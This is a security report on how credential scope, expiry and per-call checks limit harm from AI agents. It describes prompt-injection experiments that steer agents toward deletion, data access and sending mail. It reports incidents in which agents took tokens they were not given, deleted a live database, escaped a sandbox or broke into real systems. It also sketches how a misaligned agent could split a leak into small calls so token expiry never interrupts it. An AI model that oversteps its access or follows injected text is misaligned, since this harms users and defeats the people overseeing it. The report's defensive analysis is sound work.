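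Knowing where each argument in a call came from is especially useful against prompt injection. *ToolFence* (2026) describes an issuer that compares every proposed call with the user's authenticated request. The issuer also receives a record of whether each value came from the user, a named tool or the model, and it refuses the call when it is uncertain. Anthropic's approver has no such record because it is not given tool results. If the agent proposes to cancel a job the user did not name, the approver can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. Anthropic accepted this drawback to keep injected text away from the approver.

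Even an accurate record of where a value came from isn't always enough to decide whether to authorize a call. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice, the supplier's account number will normally come from the invoice. An attacker who has replaced that number does not need to forge the user's request, the record of the number's origin or the approval. The issuer would have to compare the number with another source, such as the account the user paid last time.

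## What experiments show about scope and lifetime

Two studies from October 2026 tested scope and lifetime by giving agents built on small models different credentials, planting injections and counting how many of the attacker's actions went through. One compared broad tokens with narrow ones, and the other compared permissions that last for a whole task with permissions that end after each step.

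### The same request under four kinds of authorization

Language models vary from run to run, which makes simple comparisons unreliable. If an agent with a broad token tries to delete a file, and an agent with a narrow token happens to try only to read a file, the narrow token looks protective even though it blocked nothing. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, removed this variation with paired replay. The model generates a request once, and the test software submits it under each kind of authorization, restoring the files, mail and accounts to the same state each time.

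The study used 128 scenarios, spread evenly over files, calendars, mail and payments. In each one, the agent fetched something it needed for the task, and the material contained an instruction to destroy data, disclose it, cause an outside effect such as sending mail, or gain more authority. Five small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, went through every scenario ten times. Hagverdiyev compared four kinds of authorization:

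- a broad bearer token, which was valid but did not limit actions or resources
- a scoped token, which listed the actions and resources that the task needed
- a scoped token with proof of possession, where the client also proves that it holds a secret key
- a scoped token whose limits a separate program, Open Policy Agent, enforced

In one scenario, the user asks for a summary of `report.txt`, and the scope permits only reading that file. The file contains a line telling the agent to delete it. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, requested the deletion. The service deleted the file when the request came with the broad token and refused in the other three cases. The full results follow the same pattern:

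| Model | Requests outside the task's scope | Harmful requests that ran with the broad token | Share of the model's valid decisions | Harmful requests that ran with any scoped token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 522 | 484 | 37.8% | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 629 | 465 | 36.7% | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 636 | 454 | 35.5% | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 154 | 133 | 10.4% | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 113 | 113 | 8.9% | 0 |

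The models made 2,054 requests outside the scope, and 1,649 of them ran with the broad token. The other 405 failed for unrelated reasons, such as naming a calendar that did not exist, so their failure cannot be credited to scope. The scopes did not block legitimate work. After reading the injected text, the models made 2,463 requests that their tasks allowed, and the services refused none of them.

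### What the zeros mean

A correctly enforced scope should produce zeros here, because every injection was designed to make the model request something outside the task's scope. Hagverdiyev counts a model as compromised when it makes such a request. The experiment therefore confirms that the services applied the scopes correctly and measures how much harm a broad token would have allowed. It does not measure how much harm an attacker could do within the scope, because an injection that misused a permitted action would not have counted as a compromise.

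The scoped tokens also did not make the models any less compromised. Gemma still chose to delete the report, and the service refused the request. Each model got one more turn after a refusal, and none of these follow-up requests did harm. Qwen3 4B continued safely all 113 times, but Mistral 7B did so only about 54% of the time, and its other attempts included invalid or refused requests. A safe continuation did not necessarily mean that the agent finished its task, because stopping also counted as safe.

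The scope's level of detail mattered. In another scenario, the task was to read `inventory.csv`, and the injected text told the agent to read `payroll.csv` as well. The service refused the second request because the scope named only the inventory file. An ordinary `files:read` scope would have allowed it.

Proof of possession stopped no additional harmful requests, because scope alone had already stopped them all. It was also unlikely to help, since the requests came from the legitimate client, which holds the key. In separate checks, it rejected a stolen token presented without the key and a reused proof. A clearer test would have added proof of possession to the broad token, which would probably have let through as many harmful requests as it did without it.

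All four kinds of token were still valid when the agent used them, so the study provides little direct evidence about lifetime. On Hagverdiyev's own computer, the median request with the broad token took about two milliseconds, so a token would almost never expire during a request.

Hagverdiyev also ran a small test on AgentDojo, with three banking tasks, three calendar tasks and Llama 3.2 3B as the agent. AgentDojo's scoring recorded a successful attack in 11 of 24 runs with the broad token and in none of 24 with the scoped one. But in 7 of the 24 scoped runs the agent never reached the injected text, so the token's scope can't be what prevented an attack in those runs. The agent was also barely usable. Without any injection it completed 9 of 24 runs with either token, and a third of all runs in the test ended because the model produced an invalid request. Because of these limits, the test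 adds little to the main experiment, though its result agrees.

### When a permission starts and ends

A scope can list exactly what a task needs and still give the agent too much at any one moment. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, distinguish permissions that the task never needs, permissions that the agent receives too early and permissions that it keeps too long. They measure exposure by counting the unneeded permissions at each step and adding up the counts:

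exposure = sum over all steps *t* of |*A*ₜ \ *P*ₜ|

Here *A*ₜ is the set of permissions the agent holds at step *t*, *P*ₜ is the set it needs for that step, and *A*ₜ \ *P*ₜ is whatever it holds but does not need.

Suppose an agent reads a file, changes a configuration and sends a message, and each step needs one permission. The table shows how many unneeded permissions it holds at each step under three policies:

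| Policy | Read | Configure | Send | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task scope: all three permissions for the whole task | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| On demand: each permission starts when the agent first needs it and then stays | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Step lease: each permission starts and ends with its step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under task scope, three of the six units come from permissions the agent received early, and three from permissions it had finished using. Granting permissions on demand removes only the first three. Under either policy, the agent can still read the file and change the configuration when it sends its message.

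If a task has *n* steps and each needs a different permission once, the exposure is *n*(*n* − 1) under task scope and half that on demand. A 50-step task would have an exposure of 2,450 under task scope. Because exposure grows with roughly the square of the number of steps, permissions granted too early or kept too long are a bigger problem for agents that work for hours.

Yu, Liu and colleagues applied the policies to 12 workflows of four to seven steps in storage, communication and cloud operations. They also included full access, which gives the agent every permission listed for the type of work. The average exposure was:

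| Policy | From permissions never needed | From permissions held before use | From permissions kept after use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 91.3 | 13 | 13 | 117.3 |
| Task scope | 0 | 13 | 13 | 26 |
| On demand | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Step lease | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These figures follow from the rules of each policy. No language model was involved, and the formula above gives the same averages of 26 and 13 for tasks spread evenly between four and seven steps. The total for full access also depends on how many permissions the researchers chose to list. Still, the breakdown shows that scoping permissions perfectly to the task removes most of the excess but doesn't shorten how long the agent keeps a permission it has finished using.

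### The second email

Yu, Liu and colleagues tested whether a kept permission could do harm by giving an email task to Qwen2 7B, an older open model. The agent had to read a message, draft a reply, send the approved reply and archive the original. After sending the reply, it received a delivery receipt containing an injected instruction to send a second message to an outside address.

The model tried to send the second message in all 12 runs that contained the injection. The message went out in all nine runs under full access, task scope and on-demand permissions. The step lease blocked it in the other three runs because the permission to send had ended with the approved reply. The agent then archived the original message and completed the task.

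Task scope failed here because the task required the scope to allow sending messages, and the scope did not specify how many the agent could send or when.

This demonstration does not show how often removal works. It used one model, one workflow and one injected instruction, and the three runs under each policy produced identical sequences of actions. The test software also knew exactly which permission each step needed, so the step lease represents the best possible case.

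A scope that named the approved recipient would also have stopped the second message, which was addressed to an outsider. The software checked only whether the agent could send mail. The timing of the injection also favored the step lease. If the instruction had been in the original message, the agent could have written to the outsider during the sending step, when it still had permission.

Removing a credential after use matters most when the harmful action exactly repeats a legitimate one. In a pilot for his study, Hagverdiyev saw an agent duplicate a legitimate payment, which the scope allowed because the action and the account were both correct.

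Together, the two studies support a division of labor. Scope stops actions that the task never needed, and removal after use stops repeats of actions that it did need. The table below applies each control by itself to examples from the two studies:

| What the agent tries to do | Scope that lists actions | Scope that also names files and recipients | Removal after use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a report that it should only read | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
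| Read the payroll file after it has read the inventory | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Send a second message, to an outsider | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Make the same payment twice | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |

Removal alone does not prevent the deletion because the task never uses that permission, so nothing triggers its removal.

### Expiry by clock and expiry by step

An ordinary token expires at a set time, whereas a step lease expires when the agent finishes a piece of work. In the mail test, a run under task scope took about 30 seconds and included five calls, so the approved reply and the injected message were probably only a few seconds apart. A 15-minute token would have allowed both. To allow the reply but block the injected message, a token would have had to expire in the few seconds between them, and a slightly slower agent would then have lost its permission before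 sending the reply.

Surapani and colleagues point out that when a token expires in the middle of a task, the agent has to get new authorization without any record of what the old one was for. They add that a call acceptable as the first step of a task may be unacceptable as the fiftieth. An expiry time can't reflect this, so they want the service to check the state of the task and the number of calls as well as the time.

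Expiry by step has the opposite weakness. If the agent gets stuck or avoids finishing a step, its permission could last for hours. A maximum time is therefore useful alongside a step lease, and it also limits how long a thief can use a credential copied during a long step.

A real system also needs a reliable way to tell when a step has ended. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, which ends a coding agent's temporary permissions after events the agent can't fake, such as a test that PORTICO itself ran, a message from the software that manages the workflow, or a cancellation by an authorized person. PORTICO ignores the agent's own claims that it has finished. In the main example, an agent adds a timeout setting to one file of a program and then needs to change a second file. The task's rules make that file available on request, so PORTICO grants access, then revokes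 it when the tests pass.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never removed them. Both versions completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent later tried to read a temporary file again, the version without removal allowed it all ten times and PORTICO never did. In six further cases, an injected instruction told Qwen3-Coder 30B to reuse an old permission to change files, alter version-control data or contact an outside server. The harmful action ran in all six cases without removal and in none with PORTICO.

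As with the step lease, this outcome follows from the rule, so the rule's effect on task completion is more informative. In 42 additional tests, agents completed all 42 tasks when permissions stayed and 31 when PORTICO removed them. Some permissions ended too early, some tasks had no trusted way to restore a permission, and some agents failed to ask for a new one. Santos-Grueiro also found that agents needed to request more access during a task. On 37 coding tasks, the success rate was 21% with only the starting permissions, 87% when agents could request the others, and 97% under a conventional fixed list.

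Permissions can also outlast the task. In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that approvals left over from earlier tasks raised the attack success rate by up to 35 percentage points in 508 AgentDojo cases. Matching approvals to exact resources cut the rate to 4% or less, and carrying over no approvals reduced it to zero.

Ending a permission after use is harder when nobody knows whether the use succeeded, which is why CapLease keeps a lasting record of each approval. Such a record also has to cover every agent working on the task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes an agent that is allowed to buy one item and passes the job to two others, each with permission to buy one. Together they buy two items, though each stays within its own limit. To prevent this, each agent would have to reserve the purchase in a shared record before making it,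 so that once one agent had reserved it, the other could not buy a second item. The same survey notes that removing a permission can't recall data that has already reached a recipient.

### Limits on time and limits on use

Neither October study varied a token's lifetime in minutes. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) comes closest, with a simulation that contains no language model. In the simulation, services keep accepting an agent's token until it expires, even after the agent's permission has been revoked. An agent that performs *v* operations per unit of time, with a token that lasts *T* units, can therefore perform up to *v* × *T* unauthorized operations.

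In one scenario, an agent performing 100 operations per unit of time completed 6,000 unauthorized operations with a credential that lasted 60 units. A credential that needed renewal after 50 uses limited it to 50. Revoking the token directly allowed 500, because the revocation notice took five units of time to arrive.

The limit on uses helped because the agent was fast. In a banking scenario with ten slower agents, a limit of 60 uses allowed an average of 32 unauthorized operations. Ordinary tokens allowed 30, because they expired only 20 units of time after the revocation. Parakhin used a different lifetime in each scenario but also changed the number and speed of the agents, so the results do not isolate the effect of lifetime.

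A limit on uses has the same weakness as a short lifetime if nobody has noticed the hijacking, because the issuer will renew the credential. It also caps only the number of operations and not the harm they do, and Parakhin points out that an attacker could choose the 50 most damaging ones.

*SAGA* (2025), which proposes a security system for agents, varied the number of requests each token allowed and measured the effect on delay but not on harm. Allowing fewer requests per token increased delay because agents had to contact the issuer more often. An experiment on lifetimes would be most useful if it tested slow attacks, such as copying a large archive, because credentials rarely expire in time to interrupt fast ones.

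### Tests on stronger models

Leading models follow simple injections much less often than the small models in these studies, which makes the controls harder to test. Hagverdiyev also ran his scenarios on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. After reading the injected text, they made 487 valid decisions and never requested anything outside the scope, so there were no such requests for the scoped tokens to block.

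Santos-Grueiro tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 on three tasks and found no violations, whether or not PORTICO removed old permissions. But with unrestricted access, GPT-5.5 went beyond its task in two of three runs. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 attempted the harmful action in about 0.2% of cases, compared with around 40% for the 2025 model GPT-4.1.

These low rates do not show that stronger models are safe with broad tokens. Even if Hagverdiyev's 487 decisions were independent, seeing no harmful requests would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. The decisions came from only 128 scenarios, so the uncertainty is larger. He also used simple, fixed instructions such as "delete report.txt" and did not try stronger attacks when these failed. Hossen's experiment with consent pages showed that more plausible text can still mislead fairly recent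 models (GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5).

The rate of harmful requests will therefore vary with the model and the attack. The service's check does not depend on either, so a scope that blocks a deletion requested by Gemma 3 4B would also block the same request from a much stronger model. But a stronger model may be better at finding harmful actions that the scope allows, and none of these experiments tested this possibility.

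## What incidents show about speed, lifetime and scope

The leading models in those experiments seldom requested anything outside their scope. In April 2026, however, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model, deleted a company's live database with no attacker involved. The agent had found the token it used in a file, so the incident is partly about credentials that last too long. Headlines emphasized instead that the deletion took nine seconds, which makes it look as if agents act too fast for expiry to matter.

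### PocketOS and the token in an unrelated file

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its data with Railway, a hosting company, and used the coding tool Cursor. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that Cursor's agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. When the agent ran into a credential that did not match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of storage. AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, an entry in a public collection of AI failures, dates the deletion to April 24, 2026, the day before Crane published his account.

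The agent searched for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then made a single call, and Railway deleted the volume that held the live data, along with the backups stored on it. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what caused its choice, but nothing suggests that an attacker planted the idea, so this report treats the incident as a misaligned agent using a leftover credential.

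Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. Railway's own report, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes the token as long-lived and valid for everything in the customer's account. Neither Crane nor Railway gives its exact age.

Whether expiry would have helped at PocketOS depended mainly on the time between Crane creating the token and the agent finding it, rather than on the nine seconds of harm. The earlier estimate, that a 15-minute token has a 1% chance of expiring in nine seconds, applies to an agent that already holds a valid token. If the PocketOS token had lasted an hour, the deletion would have failed unless somebody had been managing domains within the previous hour. Even critics of short lifetimes accept that they protect against leftover credentials in this way.

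A shorter token lifetime might not have stopped the agent if the file had also held a refresh token, or if the agent had kept searching and found something else that worked. In laboratory tests, other models have used credentials that nobody gave them. Still, an expired token would have blocked the route the agent took.

### Whether a narrower token was available

Crane and Railway disagree about how far a token's scope could be limited. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource, and that every token was "effectively root", with unlimited access. Abdelwahab writes that a token could cover the whole account, one workspace or one project, and that a project token could cover a single environment. He adds that outside applications could use OAuth, with permissions that the user grants individually. He concedes that the token creation process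 did not make clear which kind to choose, and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

A narrower token from that list might not have saved the database. The account, workspace and project levels limit where a token works, but Abdelwahab mentions no level that allows changing a domain but not deleting a volume. A token for staging alone could not have harmed the live data. But Crane needed the token to manage domains for what were probably the company's live services, and a project token for the live environment would probably have allowed the deletion too. To rule out the deletion, Crane would have needed a token limited to specific actions, such as changing domains.

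An issuer that checked the call against the user's request could also have stopped the deletion, because nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. A human approver might have been less likely to stop it. The call identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, and the agent thought the volume belonged to staging. If the agent had written the approval prompt, the user might well have agreed to what looked like the deletion of a test volume. To show that the volume was in production, the prompt would have had to use Railway's records.

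Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone, such as a message to the owner's phone. He trusts written instructions less. The agent was under instructions not to run destructive version-control commands unless the user asked for them, and it acknowledged in its explanation that deleting a database was far worse than running those commands.

### Recovery and delayed deletion

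When Crane published his account, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of who they were, and Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

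The agent's call had also deleted the entries for the ordinary backups, so those backups appeared to be gone. Railway keeps separate copies at another location in case of hardware failure or disaster. It later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab reports that PocketOS has all its data back. The lasting loss of data was therefore much smaller than Crane had feared, although the recovery came too late for Saturday's customers.

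Before the incident, a person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion by software through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to the API and also delays the deletion of backups.

Delayed deletion reduces *h*(*c*), the harm that a call does. Unlike a narrower scope, it doesn't remove any calls from *A*, the set that a credential permits. It therefore helps whether the token is old or new, broad or narrow, and whether the agent has made a mistake or is following an attacker's instructions. It would also have helped in the nine-second case, even if nobody had reacted within nine seconds.

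The delay protects data only if somebody notices the deletion in time. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes because customers depended on the database every day. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive on a Friday afternoon, the deletion becomes final on Sunday afternoon, possibly before anyone is back at work. Delaying the deletion of volumes also doesn't protect against an agent that overwrites records in the database or sends them to an outsider.

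Railway also encourages agents to connect through its MCP server. Its tokens are short-lived, users do not have to store them on disk, and each user chooses which workspaces and projects the agent can reach. With this setup, Cursor's agent would have had no domain token to find. An agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to use, so Abdelwahab's argument that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong. Before Railway announced its changes, Crane had objected that the server used the same authorization model that had failed him.

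### The 48,000 deleted files

The 103 seconds in the earlier calculation came from a report about Claude Code, in a case that probably involved no token. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, from September 2026, reports a developer's claim that the agent deleted 48,218 files from a live project in that time. The claim comes from a Reddit post that its author has since deleted, so it is much weaker evidence than the PocketOS case, where the customer and the hosting company agree on the main facts.

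The files were the developer's own. A coding agent on a user's computer normally runs with that user's permissions, which the operating system checks each time a program opens or deletes a file. Those permissions do not expire as a short-lived token does. A shorter token lifetime would have changed nothing unless the files were on a remote service, and the report gives no reason to think they were. The incident shows how fast an agent can do damage, but it is not an example of an agent doing damage before its credential expired.

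A similar incident shows how little a running command depends on credentials. Docker, which sells software for isolating programs, describes it in the series *Coding Agent Horror Stories*. A developer gave Claude some routine maintenance, and the agent produced a command that deleted three project folders and, because of a stray entry at the end, the developer's entire home directory. Within seconds the developer had lost documents, family photos and the store of saved passwords. Claude Code needed that store to log in to the servers that run its model, so the agent lost its own access too, but only after the command had destroyed the files.

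A narrower scope would have helped more in Docker's case than in TechRadar's. If the agent in Docker's case had been able to change only the project's folders, the home directory would have survived. In TechRadar's case, the 48,218 deleted files were in the project itself, where the agent presumably needed to make changes. Protecting them would have required a rule against deletion or a copy of the project for the agent to work on.

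Requiring approval for each command might also have helped, but only if the approval prompt made the consequences clear. A limit on the number of deletions would not depend on anyone reading a prompt. If the agent was deleting a steady 468 files a second, a limit of 100 would have stopped it after about a fifth of a second.

### Temporary credentials with a broad role

On October 8, 2026, researchers at Zenity published an attack that used a single prompt to expose the temporary credentials given to agents on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents. Zenity sells security for the platform. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how the researchers built a simple agent and asked it in a chat to fetch the credentials that the platform supplies to it and send them to an outside server, which it did. An attacker could have done the same to any public agent with a suitable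 tool for making web requests or running commands.

The credentials carried the permissions of a default role, which covered every AgentCore agent in the same account and region. The researchers could therefore call internal agents, download their code, read users' private conversations, alter agents' memories and collect stored keys for other services. *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Flaw Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Agents* (Eswar, 2026) reports that they worked from their own computer and needed nothing more from the first agent.

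Expiry should help against a thief who has copied a credential, and Cornelißen notes that these credentials stopped working after some hours. But an attacker who could still chat with the agent could presumably have asked it for new ones. The attack could also leave effects that did not expire. The researchers wrote instructions into other agents' long-term memory, telling them to visit a web page controlled by the attacker before every reply and follow the instructions there. Some of the stored keys may also have been valid for much longer than the credentials that gave access to them. A 15-minute lifetime would have left the attacker less time, but software can copy a key or write a memory in seconds.

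Tying the credentials to the agent's machine would have stopped the researchers from using them elsewhere, but an agent that can run commands could probably have made the same calls from inside the platform.

AWS does not regard this as a vulnerability. A spokesperson called it "expected and documented behavior", according to Cornelißen. AWS warns in its documentation, Eswar reports, that any code running in the agent's virtual machine can obtain the role's credentials. AWS advises customers to give an agent no more privileges than its users have, and points out that access to another customer's account requires explicit authorization.

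AWS is right that the credentials worked as designed, but customers who accepted the default did not get the narrow role AWS recommends. Unit 42 also criticized the role that AWS's starter toolkit created automatically, because it let one agent read another's stored conversations. According to *AgentCore or AgentSore*, a post by the security company Mitigant, AWS's documentation now describes the automatically created roles as intended for development and testing. Mitigant adds that organizations that missed this may be running such roles in production.

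AWS eventually narrowed the default role's permissions. Zenity had reported the exposed credentials on December 25, 2025 and the broad role on January 12, 2026. AWS made the credentials harder to fetch in February and closed the first report as "informative" in April. Zenity found the role unchanged on June 22. By September 29, the role no longer allowed calling other agents, reading private conversations or retrieving stored secrets.

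This change is the closest these incidents come to a test of scope alone, because Zenity's timeline lists no change in how long the credentials last. Someone who steals them from an agent with the new role can do far less. A role written for one agent would limit the harm further, mostly to that agent.

Authorizing each call separately would also have addressed the theft. If each grant had covered only one exact call, the agent would have had no reusable credential to send away. A service that checked requests against the agent's purpose could also have blocked a public chat agent from reading another agent's conversations.

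### Amazon's explanation of the Kiro outage

Amazon blamed excessive permissions for an earlier incident involving its own coding agent, Kiro. The Financial Times reported on February 20, 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that Kiro had contributed to an AWS outage. Amazon replied the same day that the cause was "user error, specifically misconfigured access controls", as quoted by Docker. According to LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, Amazon said the agent had broader permissions than the engineers expected.

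Amazon sells Kiro and has an interest in blaming the configuration rather than the agent. Docker, which sells a way to isolate agents, argues that the permissions resulted from a structural decision, not a simple user error. On either account, the agent had enough access to cause an outage. If Amazon's explanation is correct, a narrower scope would have prevented the outage. A shorter lifetime probably would not have, since the agent apparently used permissions it held at the time and did not need to search for an old credential.

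The effect of approval is harder to judge. Amazon says that Kiro requests authorization before it acts. Either somebody approved the harmful change, in which case a clearer approval prompt would help, or the agent was able to proceed without asking, in which case a check that it cannot bypass would help.

### How selection shapes the evidence

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* gathers 188 cases in which agents did harm "without any attackers involved". Cyera sells products for securing AI agents, so it benefits when such harm looks common. The collection makes it hard to dismiss PocketOS as a freak accident. But it can't show how often agents cause damage, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without causing any. It also can't show how misalignment compares with hijacking, because it deliberately excludes attacks and so would leave out the AgentCore research.

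A more basic problem is that collections of incidents leave out the attempts that expiry stopped. When an agent tries an expired token, the service returns an error, and nobody writes a post about it. Suppose agents try 1,000 old credentials in a year and 900 of them have expired. Only the other 100 can lead to harm, so every credential in a list of the resulting incidents will have been valid. Expiry stopped nine attempts in ten, but a reader of that list might conclude that it never helps. The same applies to narrow scopes and refused calls.

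Fast harm also attracts more attention than slow harm. A nine-second deletion is more likely to make the news than an agent that slowly copies files for a week, which the victim may never notice. Expiry has the best chance of interrupting an agent when the harm is slow, so published incidents probably make short lifetimes look less useful than they are.

Summaries can add errors. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor that the OECD labels as AI-generated, describes a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. The 30 hours may come from Crane's post, which says he had waited that long for an answer from Railway. By then his customers were working again from the old backup. The summary also leaves out the recovery, which the AI Incident Database includes. Counting outages or lost databases from such entries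 would overstate the harm in this case.

Both first-hand accounts have a slant. Crane wrote while his company was still in trouble and after he had contacted lawyers, and Railway was defending its product. The facts they agree on, such as the token's broad permissions and the immediate deletion, are therefore more reliable than either side's view of who was to blame.

### What each control would have changed

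Nobody reran these incidents with different credentials, so most answers about what would have happened are inferences, labeled as such in the table. Of the four incidents, only PocketOS would probably have been prevented by a shorter credential lifetime.

| | PocketOS | 48,218 files | AgentCore | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Credential** | API token found in an unrelated file | Probably none beyond the user's own file permissions (inference) | Temporary credentials for the agent's role | Permissions given to the agent, form unknown |
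| **Age** | Exact age unknown, but the token was long-lived | Not applicable | Current when fetched, valid for hours | Unknown |
| **Breadth** | Whole Railway account | At least the live project | All AgentCore agents in the account and region | Broader than engineers expected, according to Amazon |
| **Duration of the harm** | 9 seconds | 103 seconds, according to a deleted post | Unknown | Unknown |
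| **Shorter lifetime** | Would probably have prevented it (inference) | No effect (inference) | Less time for the thief, but little protection (inference) | Probably no effect (inference) |
| **Narrower scope** | Would have prevented it if the scope excluded deletion (inference) | Would have helped only with a rule against deletion or a separate copy (inference) | AWS's narrower role removed the most serious permissions (documented) | Would have prevented it if Amazon's explanation is correct (inference) |
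| **Per-call check** | Would probably have prevented it if the check used the user's request or Railway's records (inference) | Might have prevented it if the prompt showed what the command would delete (inference) | Would have left no reusable credential to steal (inference) | Depends on whether somebody approved the change (inference) |
| **Delayed deletion** | Would have kept the data recoverable for 48 hours (inference from Railway's later change) | Would have kept the files recoverable (inference) | No effect on stolen conversations and keys (inference) | Unknown |

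## Harm done within the agent's permissions

Suppose a user asks an agent to answer the day's routine email. The agent needs access to read the user's mailbox and send mail from it. Its tokens grant only that access, expire after five minutes and work only for the software that received them. One message contains a hidden line telling any AI assistant to include the past month's correspondence in its reply, and the agent does so. The leak takes a few seconds, and the tokens do not prevent it because they are still valid and every call is within their scope.

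Tighter credentials do little to prevent this. Limiting replies to people who have written to the user would not exclude the attacker, who has done so. Allowing only one reply per message would not help either, because the attacker needs only one. A single-use grant could cover the exact text of the reply, but someone would then have to read every reply before approving it, and people who approve many requests stop reading closely.

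The earlier measure of scope, the harm from the worst single call, misses the problem because neither permission is dangerous alone. An agent that can only read has no way to pass anything on, and an agent that has read nothing private has nothing to leak. The harm comes from the combination:

*h*(read, then send) > *h*(read) + *h*(send)

A credential determines which calls a service accepts, but it contains no record of what the agent read before making them. If the permitted actions can do harm, then no property of the credential is enough to prevent it.

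This limit matters most for open-ended tasks. Permission to make a single $300 payment to one card leaves almost nothing to misuse, because it allows only the task itself. Permission to answer email can't be narrowed this way, because nobody knows the right replies until the agent has read the messages. The user could allow the agent only to write drafts, but would then have to check and send every reply.

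### How hijacked and misaligned agents differ

A hijacking begins when the agent reads the attacker's text. It may end with the session, when that text leaves the model's context, unless the agent has saved it to memory. The attacker often has to write the instruction without knowing what the mailbox contains. The instruction also stays in the message, where an investigator can find it, so an attacker who expects discovery has good reason to take everything at once.

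A misaligned agent may have acquired its unwanted aim in training. The aim is then present in every session, and the issuer gives each new token to an agent that already has it, so the agent has no need to act before a token expires. Other agents that run on the same model may share the aim, and an investigator would find no injected text.

Token expiry works well against slow harm only when the harm has to run continuously on a token that nobody renews. Suppose an agent with access to 2,000 confidential messages sends 40 email replies a day, and ten of them each include details from a different message. After 200 days it has disclosed details from all 2,000. If it works eight hours a day with 15-minute tokens, 6,400 tokens expire in that time without interrupting any disclosure, because each one takes a single call. A misaligned agent can divide the harm into small, acceptable-looking calls,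 or behave well until somebody gives it broader permissions.

An attacker who hijacks an agent knows where to send stolen mail and what it is worth, whereas a misaligned agent may have nobody to send it to. Theft and leaks are therefore more natural aims for a hijacker, while a misaligned agent is more likely to do damage by pursuing its task too hard.

Better models do not remove this second risk. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions "nobody thought to write down". Its answer is to put hard limits on what an agent can reach. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, quotes Anthropic's example that no user, model or attacker can extract credentials that never enter the agent's environment. The same approach can't protect the mailbox, because an agent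 that answers email has to read the messages in it.

### Laboratory evidence on models that take access

The agent that leaks ten messages a day is hypothetical. Developers have found models that took access nobody had given them, but the models did so to finish a task.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners in April, describes misaligned actions as rare but potentially "very concerning". According to a passage of the card quoted on the discussion site Hacker News, earlier versions of the model obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including some for messaging and source control.

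In a September system card, Anthropic reported overreach in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single model responses), or fewer than 100 per million. It judged that the overreach served the user's task rather than an independent goal, and it found no long-term strategic deception in its monitoring. A testing partner also saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

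More serious cases became public in July. OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke out of a test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. Each model was told to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were also told that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it on. They ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

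One model reached a database at a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Another published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The third broke into a company's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real. Anthropic judged that the models were pursuing their assigned task, saw no evidence that they had goals of their own, and considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

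Anthropic withdrew part of that judgment in September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident and classifies the behavior as misaligned. It identifies two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify its actions, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that the internet it had reached was simulated. When researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that it was real, the model's behavior hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still found no goal beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide evidence. An agent can therefore be misaligned and do real damage while trying only to finish its task.

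These agents did not depend on speed either. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, equal to the combined lifetimes of 40 to 136 consecutive 15-minute tokens.

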